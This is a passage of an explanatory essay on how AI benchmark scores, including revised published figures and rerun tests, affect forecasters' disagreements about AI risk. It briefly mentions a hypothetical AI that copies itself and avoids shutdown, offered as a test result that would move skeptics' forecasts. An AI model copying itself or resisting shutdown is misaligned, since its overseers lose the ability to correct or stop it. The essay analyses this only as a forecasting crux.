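Published scores can also change after people start arguing about them. The Next Web, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its announcement after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a launch, when developers are still adjusting the model and its harness. Both explanations fit the changes,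 and no one could tell which is right without a record of every run.

### Did realistic tasks narrow the dispute?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy cited the adversarial collaboration, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds. The published results support this only in part. Skeptics said they would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%, if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Most other advances in AI's abilities had little effect on their forecast.

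The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that forecasts about better benchmarks might make better cruxes. The participants couldn't consider RLI or GDPval, which came out more than two years after the collaboration. Nobody seems to have tested the suggestion by asking skeptics and proponents, before a new score comes out, how each possible result would change their views.

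Public statements from 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence because few people attach probabilities to them, but they suggest that work-task benchmarks have changed what people disagree about. Brand and Burnham, for example, question whether completing more tasks amounts to doing a profession, not whether agents will complete them. This disagreement is narrower than the one in 2023, when some experts thought the technology would soon reach fundamental limits. Researchers could study the newer question by tracking what happens to jobs as scores rise.

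Yet Marcus made his concession about Astra after a game result. Games can evidently change a critic's view of what AI can do if the critic has a theory that connects the game to that ability. Games have done less to settle disputes about AI's effect on the economy, where no such theory is widely shared.

The disagreement may also start well before anyone looks at a score. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that this puts a heavier burden on the concerned side. Skeptics can point to the historical record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain each step.

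People also treat each other's views as evidence. Of the events that Rosenberg and colleagues tested, the most informative for skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds, and safety researchers' views were among the most informative for the concerned group. Rosenberg's team thinks this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only after learning something important. A benchmark could therefore influence many skeptics by first convincing a few whose judgement the others respect.
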